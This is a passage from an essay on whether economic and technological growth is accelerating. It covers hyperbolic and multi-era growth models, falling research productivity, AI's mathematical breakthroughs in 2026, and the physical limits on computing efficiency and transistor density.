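Kremer argued that random errors in the data should hide the pattern he found, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast, and so pairs small populations with rapid growth. He also thought that the atlas's compilers pictured history as a series of jumps and plateaus, which would work against his model. But a single wrong figure at a critical date can still create a trend. Kremer's main series puts the population in the year 1 at 170 million, which gives growth of 0.037 per cent a year in the ten thousand years before that date and 0.073 per cent in the sixteen centuries after it. John Durand's estimate, one of the alternatives in Kremer's appendix, is about 300 million. With that figure, the two rates become 0.043 and 0.037 per cent, and the acceleration disappears.

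In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use. He still thought continuous acceleration was the better theory, because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, a period with good data, and because populations had grown far more slowly before farming. Replying to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman argued that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to output. He added that growth also reaches infinity at a definite date, only later, if it rises less than proportionally.

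### Separate eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, replaced the single curve with a series of eras, in each of which output grew at a constant rate. His sum of four exponentials matched De Long's output series with an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. The comparison somewhat favours the exponentials, since they have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. In Hanson's model, output doubled every 230,000 years among hunters, every 860 years among farmers, every 58 years in the stage that followed, and every 15 years in the industrial era.

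If Hanson is right, growth sped up while industry was replacing farming as its main source, and stopped speeding up once that change was complete. Birth rates would then not be needed to explain why the acceleration ended.

Hanson preferred another version, with three eras that could blend gradually. In it, industrial growth has a doubling time of 6.3 years and overtakes the older kind only in 2020. The world economy should then be growing at the average of the two rates, about 5.5 per cent a year, and still speeding up. Over the two decades before 2020, it grew by less than 4 per cent a year. His preferred version has therefore done no better than the hyperbolic models at anticipating the slowdown. It also suggested, by extrapolation from three past transitions, that output would double about every two weeks if a new era brought a speed-up as large as the earlier ones.

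### Roodman's model

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) returned to a single curve but added chance. In his model, output tends to grow faster as it gets larger, while random shocks such as plagues and wars push it up or down, and each shock affects all later growth. He estimated that the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so when output doubles, the growth rate increases by 46 per cent. Simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC diverged widely. Output exploded before 3000 BC in one of them, and in others it had not done so by AD 5000.

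Starting from actual output in 2019, the model's projected output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is practically zero. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the same median date. He does not expect infinite output, but treats the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than economists usually assume. The median forecast would require growth to rise very soon. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, then his colleague, reports that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

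Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then comparing the next figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier growth. After 1990, four figures in a row were low relative to the simulations.

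Alexander's theory predicts those low figures. Roodman's model contains only total output, so it treats a dollar spent on a tractor as speeding up future growth as much as a dollar that feeds another inventor. It can't represent a break in the link between wealth and family size. Its forecast therefore depends on that link, which Alexander says has gone, or on something else taking its place.

### Was the Industrial Revolution a break?

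Alexander, following Christiano, doubts that the Industrial Revolution changed the growth of total output much. On his reading, world output was already accelerating along a smooth curve and stayed on it. But families can have only so many children, so once technology was improving faster than the population could grow, the surplus raised incomes instead of supporting more people. Output per person then seemed to take off suddenly.

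The statistical evidence is mixed. Using all his data, Kremer found no significant change in 1800 in the relation between population and its growth, but he found one when he ended the series in 1960. Roodman's three surprises in a row are stronger evidence of a break, and he concluded that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern. Yakovenko's population curves also changed course in about 1700, too early for factories to be the cause. The best-measured part of the record thus looks more like a burst than a smooth continuation, though a two-century burst is hard to distinguish from a steep part of a noisy curve.

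If there was a burst, the acceleration before 1960 is much weaker evidence of what would have happened afterward. A world economy moving from one steady growth rate to a higher one would have stopped accelerating at some point even if families had stayed large.

### Output per person before and after 1960

Total output grows partly because there are more people to produce it. When population growth slows, growth in total output slows too, even if technology improves as fast as ever. The next table separates the two, using Christiano's doubling times up to 1995 and Roodman's observation that output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

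| Period | World output (% a year) | Population (% a year) | Output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860–1900 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 1900–1940 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1940–1960 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1960–1975 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1975–1995 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The doubling times are rounded and the last row comes from a different series, so differences of half a point mean little. Even so, growth in output per person was fastest in the fifteen years after 1960 and has shown no clear trend since. Slower population growth accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in output growth between 1960–75 and 2000–19. Most of the slowdown that Alexander saw in total output may therefore have come from slower population growth, with no change in the pace of invention. World Bank figures show a similar levelling off. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene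 and Predicting Its Future* (2017) found that the growth rate of world output was settling towards about 2.5 per cent a year, which makes growth roughly exponential.

World averages also mix new technology with the spread of old technology. Japan after the war and China after 1980 grew fast largely by adopting what other countries had already invented. Growth in the richest countries is a better guide to the pace of invention, and that growth had stopped accelerating long before 1960. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) shows that output per person in the United States has risen by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, the car and the computer did not raise that rate for long.

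This does not necessarily refute the population theory, but it does mean the acceleration ended earlier. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson places the break in the late nineteenth century, when people in the industrial countries began to have smaller families as they grew richer. Alexander also wrote that Britain had left the accelerating path by about 1900. If most new technology came from these countries, their birth rates should matter more than the world's, and 1960 is mainly when the rest of the world followed.

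There is a further difficulty with blaming population for the steady growth since 1960. The ideas equation depends on the number of researchers, and that number has risen much faster than the population. In the United States, research employment grew by 3.2 per cent a year from 1981 to 2002, about three times as fast as the population. Jones's rough accounts for the United States since the 1950s divide the 2 per cent annual growth in output per person as follows:

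| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Population growth supplied only about 15 per cent of the total. The split between population growth and the growing share of researchers is uncertain, because Jones had to assume the strength of the link between researchers and output to separate them. But if it is even roughly right, slower population growth cannot by itself have ended acceleration in the 1960s, because countries were adding researchers quickly in other ways. Those additions kept growth at 2 per cent but did not raise it, which suggests that improvement was becoming harder. On Jones's figures, population matters more for the future, because the shares of people in research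 and in work cannot rise forever. If population growth were the only source left, and continued at its past rate, output per person would grow by 0.3 per cent a year.

### From numbers of people to human development

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen accepts that population left its hyperbolic path in about 1962 but denies that the loop had to break. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), starts from a model by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues:

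dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

N is the population, T is technology, and a, b and c are constants. In the first equation, the population grows towards bT, the number of people that technology can support. The second is the simplest case of the ideas equation, with λ = 1 and β = 0. Together they closely reproduce population growth from 500 BC to 1962.

Heylighen argues that when life becomes safer, parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Those children grow up healthier, richer and better educated, so each can contribute more inventions, and better technology then further improves health and education. On this view, growth in what each person can do has replaced growth in the number of people, and technology should continue along its hyperbolic path.

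He cites the speed of long-distance communication as evidence that technology is accelerating. A courier carrying a letter for a month delivered about 0.03 bits a second, the telegraph about 3, and the first links between computers in the 1960s about 300. The best fibre-optic cables of 2007 carried billions. But the last step compares an early computer link with the most powerful cables available. A basic modem of 2007 managed about 60,000 bits a second, which is 200 times the speed of the 1960s link rather than millions of times. That is still faster progress than between the telegraph and the 1960s, but long-distance communication was one of the most successful technologies of the period.

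Heylighen suggested measuring the wider effect through productivity, but the productivity record contradicts his view. Productivity in American private business, which is output after allowing for the labour and capital used, grew by 1.1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 per cent from 2003 to 2022. More schooling did raise incomes during the twentieth century, as he would expect. But people can spend only so many years in school, and Jones noted that the shares of young Americans finishing high school and college had levelled off since the 1990s. For education to replace a growing population, each generation would have to learn more per hour than its parents did, in proportion to what the parents knew, and Jones found essentially no evidence of this.

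## Do discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made?

Research employment in the United States has grown much faster than the population, yet output per person has not grown any faster than before. A common explanation is that people solve the easiest valuable problems first, so each further advance takes more time, equipment or people than the last. If so, Kurzweil's better tools have to offset this increase before they can speed up progress.

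### Research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort spent on it. It measures effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Extra spending on machines therefore counts as more effort, even if a laboratory hires no one.

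The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown by about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously. Research effort on chips grew 18-fold over the same period. Alexander illustrates this with round numbers in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). If 1,000 scientists were enough to produce that growth in 1971, the same growth now takes 18,000. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate per scientist, has therefore fallen 18-fold. That is a fall of about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves productivity roughly every ten years.

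Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in other fields:

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.1% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 3.5% |
| Whole American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 5.1% |

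Corn yields kept rising, but more slowly by the end, so research productivity fell by more than effort rose. Drug companies brought out more new drugs a year in 2015 than in 1970, but far fewer than nine times as many.

Crops make a good test because the product has hardly changed. Clancy, an economist who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, points out that an ear of corn is more or less the same as it was fifty years ago, while a phone is a different thing. But the result depends on which research one counts. The figures in the table cover only work on better seeds. Including research on weeds and pests reduces the fall in corn researchers' productivity to 12-fold and turns the result for cotton into a slight rise. An early draft of the paper put the growth in chip research at more than 75-fold, four times the published figure.

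Bloom and colleagues estimated how many years of life each published clinical trial on cancer saved per 100,000 people. The figure rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years to just over one by 2006. A young field may therefore go through a period in which each discovery makes the next one easier, as Kurzweil's law requires, before discoveries start to get harder.

Chips are the most famous example of falling research productivity, but far from the worst. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling took only about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. For the American economy as a whole, Jones's estimate of β in the ideas equation implies that maintaining the growth rate after productivity has doubled takes about eight times as many researchers.

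A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why anyone should expect a researcher to keep producing the same percentage improvement. Counting absolute gains instead makes an enormous difference for chips. The number of transistors added per researcher rose about 160,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because each year's improvement once added hundreds of transistors to a chip and later added more than a billion. The choice of measure matters much less for the whole economy. American output per person rose about sixfold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so at an unchanged growth rate people would have gained six times as many dollars a year from 23 times as much research. Research productivity across the economy therefore fell whether gains are measured in dollars or percentages.

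### The burden of knowledge

Rising research costs may have causes other than a shortage of easy problems. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones proposed that researchers face a growing "burden of knowledge". Newton's successors had to learn what he knew before they could add to it, and their own successors had to learn more still. This burden would slow research even if the remaining problems were no harder than the old ones, because researchers would spend more of their lives learning what is already known.

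If Jones is right, inventors should be starting later, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century show all three trends, with team size growing by about 17 per cent a decade. In a separate study, Jones found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their main discoveries about six years later in life at the end of the century than at its start, partly because the whole population had got older. But they had also begun producing major ideas about eight years later, and they did not make up for the late start by being more productive in middle age.

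Large teams and late starts have other possible causes, such as cheap communication and a shortage of permanent university posts. A study of physicists by Jones and Bruce Weinberg is more persuasive because it includes a period when the burden suddenly lightened. In the 1920s quantum mechanics made much older physics less relevant, so young physicists could reach the frontier quickly. The share of Nobel-winning physicists who did their prize work by age 30 peaked at 31 per cent in 1923 and later fell close to zero. A new field can lighten the burden, at least until it builds up a large literature of its own.

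If discoveries are getting harder because the easy problems have been solved, anyone who takes up research will face the same shortage. But if the cause is the time people need to learn, better teaching, better search tools or a different kind of researcher could reduce it.

### Innovations per head

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, argued that innovation had been declining for more than a century. He took more than 7,000 important events from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven events per billion people a year, roughly the same as in 1600, and Huebner expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. American patents per head had peaked in 1915.

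The world produced seven important innovations a year per billion people in both 1600 and 2005, but population growth raised the total from about four a year to about 45. Most of the people added since 1873 lived in countries that did little research, which lowers the rate per person even if discoveries are no harder to make. Historians may also need decades to recognise an important invention, so recent years may seem to have produced fewer than they did. The short lists of milestones behind Kurzweil's chart have the opposite bias, since their compilers remembered recent events best.

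John Smart, a futurist who founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation, replied that more and more innovation takes place inside machines, where the people who compile such histories do not notice it. A modern car, for example, contains many small improvements that its driver never sees. Huebner answered that if those people could not notice an innovation, it was probably minor. Smart is right that a list of events misses gradual improvement. But if most of the acceleration is invisible, those who believe in it need some other measure, and the economic one does not support their claim.

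The economist Robert Gordon used that measure in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). By his figures, American productivity, after allowing for labour and capital, grew by 1.89 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 0.65 per cent from 1970 to 2014. Growth recovered to about 1 per cent between 1994 and 2004, when businesses adopted the internet, then fell to 0.4 per cent. Gordon argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century could happen only once. A city gains only once from replacing its horses with motor vehicles or connecting its homes to clean water.

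Tyler Cowen, another economist who thinks the easy gains have gone, expects the slowdown to end. *Draft for comment*, an essay on whether harder ideas must lead to stagnation, contrasts him with Gordon. Gordon foresees "the death of innovation, the end of growth", while Cowen promises in his book's subtitle that America will eventually feel better. Gordon's figures show when growth slowed, but not whether the slowdown will end. The rapid growth of 1920 to 1970 came largely from inventions several decades old, so productivity can grow slowly even while invention is strong.

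### Exponential effort and linear progress

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, makes the stronger claim that science has advanced only linearly despite exponential growth in the effort put into it. Chollet, an AI researcher, cites estimates that the number of scientists doubled about every fifty years from 1500 to 1900 and rose tenfold in fifty years during the twentieth century. Yet Chollet judges that physics made no more progress from 1940 to 1990 than in the previous fifty years, and that knowledge of algorithms had grown only a few times broader since 1960 while computers had become a million times faster. Chollet dismisses patent counts as evidence of faster progress because they mainly measure how many people work in a field.

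The essay supports this with a simple model. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random amount of required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each makes the most valuable combination of remaining discoveries that 100 points of effort allows. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries are worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concludes that discovery gets exponentially harder, so exponentially growing effort produces linear progress.

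The model does not support that conclusion. If the values fell exponentially, 801 and 310 would be followed by 120, not 246. The values are much closer to those expected if the total grew as the square root of the number of researchers, which would make the second contribution worth 332 and the third 255. Under a square-root rule, four times as many researchers produce twice the total. If the number who had ever worked in the field grew by 4 per cent a year, the total value of its discoveries would grow exponentially rather than linearly, at about 2 per cent a year, until the pool was nearly empty.

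Chollet says he has no data and offers the model as "something you've read on a random blog". Linear progress needs a stronger assumption, that every equal step forward multiplies the necessary effort by the same factor. Whether science fits this assumption also depends on the unit used to measure progress. A chip's transistor count grows exponentially, but its number of doublings grows linearly, so Kurzweil could call the same record exponential and Chollet could call it linear. There is no agreed unit for measuring whether people understand physics twice as well as before.

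Chollet later added that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplied the missing data. They asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and say which was more important. Physicists favoured those from the 1910s to the 1930s, while chemists and biologists slightly favoured newer ones. So the importance of the best discoveries had changed little, although science had become vastly bigger. This fits Chollet's account, but comparing only prizewinning work cannot show whether the number of discoveries just below that level has grown.

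Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument in 2011, called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, the human brain. The closer researchers look at it, the more variation they find, so it gets harder to understand as they learn more. Each answer also reveals new questions, which makes this different from running out of easy problems. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their case that software with human-level intelligence would have to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045.

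Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be much simpler than its finished wiring. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, which can be compressed to about 50 million because much of it repeats, and only part of that concerns the brain. The brain gets its complexity by repeating and adapting a limited number of patterns. Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly. The time needed to solve one benchmark problem in production planning fell from 82 years in 1988 to about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is also evidence against Chollet's view of algorithms, although a single benchmark may have improved unusually fast.

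The genome's small size is weak evidence that the brain is simple, because short instructions can produce results that are very hard to understand. Still, the complexity brake has been a poor forecast of AI progress. Engineers took the third route, training neural networks on large amounts of data, which did not require a detailed understanding of the brain. Neuroscience may be as hard as Allen and Greaves thought, but that does not rule out other routes to AI.

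### Less disruptive papers and patents

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in Nature of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They wanted to know whether new work was replacing earlier work or building on it, and judged this from later citations. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors should cite it alone. If it extends them, later authors should cite them too. The index they used is

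disruptiveness = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

The average disruptiveness of scientific papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. In the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to almost zero. For patents, the average fell by 79 to 92 per cent between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same each year, so the average fell partly because so many other papers appeared.

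Vincent Holst and colleagues found in 2024 that gaps in the data could explain much of the decline. When a database has no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so the paper scores 1 if anyone cites it. Such gaps are much more common among old papers. If 36 per cent of the papers from 1945 had no recorded references and the rest averaged zero, the average score for that year would be 0.36. Holst's team found that the decline largely disappeared when they allowed for these papers. Other researchers found a similar problem in the patent data, which left out references to patents from before 1976.

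Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a decline remained after they excluded or adjusted for works without references, but the original figures almost certainly exaggerate the decline. Authors also cite more works than they used to, which can lower the index without any change in the quality of research. The study is therefore much weaker evidence than the spending and yield data that discovery has become harder.

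### New fields and more researchers

Critics of the pessimistic view often reply that discoveries also supply new tools, which can make hard problems easy. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from roughly $10 million in 2007 to about $10,000 in 2011, after laboratories switched to a new kind of machine. If the cost had halved every two years, it would have fallen only fourfold. Biologists could then study thousands of genomes, which nobody could have afforded before.

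Chollet expected this objection and argued that new fields also get harder to find, because people founded the most important ones first. Corn yields may be harder to raise than before, but researchers' overall productivity need not fall if they can move to better opportunities. Bloom and colleagues tried to test this by also studying firms, which can change their products, and found that their research productivity fell by about 10 per cent a year on average. Across the whole economy, including every field that has opened since the 1930s, they found that research productivity fell 41-fold.

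That is strong evidence that new fields have not made up for the decline in old ones, although the whole-economy figure has weaknesses. Productivity growth depends on more than ideas. It falls in recessions, even though no knowledge is lost, and it counts free services poorly. Many inventions also take decades to affect it. But for research productivity to have stayed constant while effort grew 23-fold, these errors would have to be extremely large.

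Falling research productivity is compatible with steady progress, as *Draft for comment* stresses when it criticises people who read the study as proof of stagnation. Chips improved at about the same percentage rate for more than forty years because the industry kept adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep output per person growing at a constant rate. About 1 per cent of American workers are researchers. If the workforce stayed the same size and wages and methods did not change the calculation, doubling at that rate would make every worker a researcher in about 86 years. Other countries can supply some of the additional researchers, as China already does, but their supply is also limited.

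If research productivity falls by 5.1 per cent a year, research effort has to grow at about that rate just to keep growth steady. To double the growth rate over twenty years, effort would have to grow by at least 8.6 per cent a year, and probably more, because faster progress would also use up the easier ideas sooner. American research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied. The opposing case therefore gives good reasons to expect progress to continue, but much weaker reasons to expect it to accelerate as long as people do the research.

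### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI solved several mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. These solutions test the argument unusually well, because a mathematical problem stays the same while the people and machines working on it change.

AI models improved suddenly at mathematics. djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people were mocking the models a few years ago for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In the middle of 2025 the best models matched the world's strongest high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 7 September 2026 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a result on the Euler equations, which describe the flow of fluids without friction. The next day OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the corresponding equations for fluids with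 friction always have smooth solutions. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, compared the moment to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov at chess. On 20 November Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

The human effort spent on the Riemann hypothesis rose for 167 years without producing a proof, partly because mathematicians have short careers and need years to learn even one specialty. Someone who had plotted that effort might have concluded that the problem was close to the limit of what anyone could discover. An AI model, however, can draw on the literature of many specialties at once, so it avoids much of what Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge. The results of 2026 therefore suggest that this burden, as well as a shortage of easy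 problems, had been holding mathematics back.

AI models learned from what mathematicians had written, and the ideas of the past 167 years may have brought the proof within reach. No one can yet calculate research productivity for AI in mathematics as Bloom and colleagues did for chips. That would require the cost of failed attempts as well as successful ones, and Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, complains that AI companies refuse to disclose their negative results.

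Some problems remain hard for machines too. In *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), the slides for a talk in October, Tao wrote that most problems at the frontier of mathematics were still unsolved even after massive spending on computation. Problems can be arbitrarily difficult, and no method can solve some of them. Faster solvers can therefore make a lot of progress without running out of problems.

Mathematicians may run short of good problems, however. In a thread of posts on 8 September, Tao compared mathematics to a region surrounded by ocean but without drinking water. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding some absurdly distant digit of pi, but the answer would teach mathematicians almost nothing. Fruitful problems are much rarer, and Tao thinks AI is using them up faster than people can replace them. Even a rumour that someone is working on a promising problem can now set off a large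 AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping their best ideas secret. If so, easy problems can run out even when solving them takes little effort, and mathematicians will be short of questions worth asking rather than proofs. But djbinder notes that mathematics is cumulative, so each proved theorem stays available for later work, and some will lead to new questions.

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major problems. But in their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they argue that solutions are only a proxy for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the proof until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists warn that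 a rapid supply of answers marked true or false could damage this process. By 18 September more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration, and *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reported growing alarm among mathematicians.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicted that the objections would become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argued that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their idea of what understanding is. They came to accept proofs that rely on computers. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the theory of symmetry, fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians may have to interpret an AI's proof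 as a community, as they did with the classification.

The pace of discovery in mathematics, measured by the number of solutions, rose enormously in 2026. The increase in what mathematicians understand is smaller and has not yet been measured, because people still have to read, simplify and teach the results. The medallists' complaint also applies to older evidence in this dispute, such as counts of patents and papers, which can rise without a matching rise in knowledge.

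The results also do not automatically apply to chips, crops or drugs. According to *Math 2.0*, AI has succeeded in mathematics because computers can check proofs, mathematicians can do all of their work digitally, and there is a huge body of good material to learn from. Plant breeders, by contrast, have to wait for corn to grow, and drug companies have to wait to see how patients respond. The results in mathematics show that a long record of human failure is poor evidence that a problem is close to unsolvable, but they do not show how much of the 52-fold fall in research productivity for corn came from the limits of human researchers and how much from the limits of the plant.

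## What limits does physics set, and when would they be reached?

AI may overcome the limits of human researchers, but the laws of physics still limit how good some technologies can become. Murphy's 2022 Nature Physics article, *Limits to economic growth*, gives the example of lamps. LEDs produce ten times as much light per watt as filament bulbs, and physics allows at most about another threefold improvement. If lamps keep improving tenfold per century, they will reach that limit in about fifty years.

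Physics sets a ceiling on how well a technology can perform. Some processes also take a minimum time, such as the months a corn plant needs to ripen, so a technology far below its ceiling may still advance slowly because each experiment takes so long. The ceilings on computing and energy matter most for forecasts of endless acceleration.

### Heat and computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, the smallest unit of information. The minimum is

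E = k · T · ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it does not move to another part of the computer, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

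Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. An AND gate, one of their basic circuits, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that year, performs about 1.4 trillion operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Because an operation erases many bits, the room for improvement is smaller than the 28 doublings in efficiency this ratio implies. Adding two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result erases about eight bits, and the steps in between erase a few more. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought,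 assumes ten erased bits per operation and about 10^13 operations per joule for current chips. On those assumptions, chips are about 22 doublings, or a factor of about three million, from the limit. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, they would reach it in just under sixty years.

Ordinary silicon chips will probably stop improving much earlier. To store a bit reliably, a transistor needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy, and even a simple multiplication switches dozens of transistors. Chips also spend energy charging the wires between transistors, and the charge that a given length of wire holds has barely changed since 2007. Given these constraints, Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency can rise about 207-fold, or nearly eight doublings, which would take until about 2044 at the recent pace. Their margin of error is roughly a factor of five either way,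 but this moves the date by only about six years.

This ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and efficiency rose 207-fold, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much computing. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every 15 months, as it has since 2000, it would reach that limit in 14 years.

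### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation using only reversible operations, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. One suitable circuit takes in three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the output an AND gate would give for the first two. Such a computer could in principle return the energy it used to a battery instead of losing it as heat.

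Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones, but Ho and colleagues left them out of their estimate because using them would require a substantial redesign of chips. A reversible computer would still give off some heat, since correcting an error erases information.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) projected that computing's energy efficiency would reach Landauer's limit in 15 to 60 years, and described reversible computing as the only way around that limit. The projection assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years, its average pace since 1946. If it doubled every 2.7 years instead, reaching the limit would take about 26 to 103 years.

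### Transistors in 2026

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation after a length, but that length is no longer the size of any part of the chip. On a "3 nm" chip, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, and a 2022 industry roadmap projected that this distance would shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in the other direction, 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that the Belgian research centre Imec plans "0.3 nm" chips. The repeating unit of a silicon crystal is about 0.5 nanometres wide, so the name cannot be a measurement.

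Transistors are still getting denser, but slowly. TSMC (2026), the largest contract chipmaker, plans to produce its A14 process from 2028 and says it will fit over 20 per cent more logic into the same area than N2, which went into production in late 2025. At that rate, density would take about eleven years to double, compared with two under Moore's law. In April 2026, TSMC announced A14's successor, A13, which takes up 6 per cent less area. According to TrendForce, this means shrinking lengths by only about 3 per cent, and production will start in 2029. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that another process, A16, has slipped to 2027.

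Research chips are further ahead. *IBM's 0.7nm chip claim revives debate over semiconductor node naming* (Liang, 2026) describes one that IBM unveiled in June, with nearly 100 billion transistors in an area about the size of a fingernail. IBM fitted 50 billion into a similar area in 2021, so even in the laboratory the doubling took five years. *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the new chip consists of two wafers bonded together and offers up to 50 per cent more performance or 70 per cent better energy efficiency than IBM's "2 nm" technology.

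Bonding wafers is a step towards the three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil expected to succeed flat chips. Stacking lets engineers fit in more transistors without making them smaller. But every layer gives off heat, so a taller stack needs either better cooling or more efficient transistors. Computing may therefore keep improving despite the slow growth in density, but energy efficiency becomes more important.

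### A kilogram of matter

Lloyd asked in 2000 how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if engineers could build anything the laws of physics allow. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can perform at most

2E/(πħ)

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules. The maximum is therefore about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, and in a volume of one litre the computer could store about 10^31 bits.

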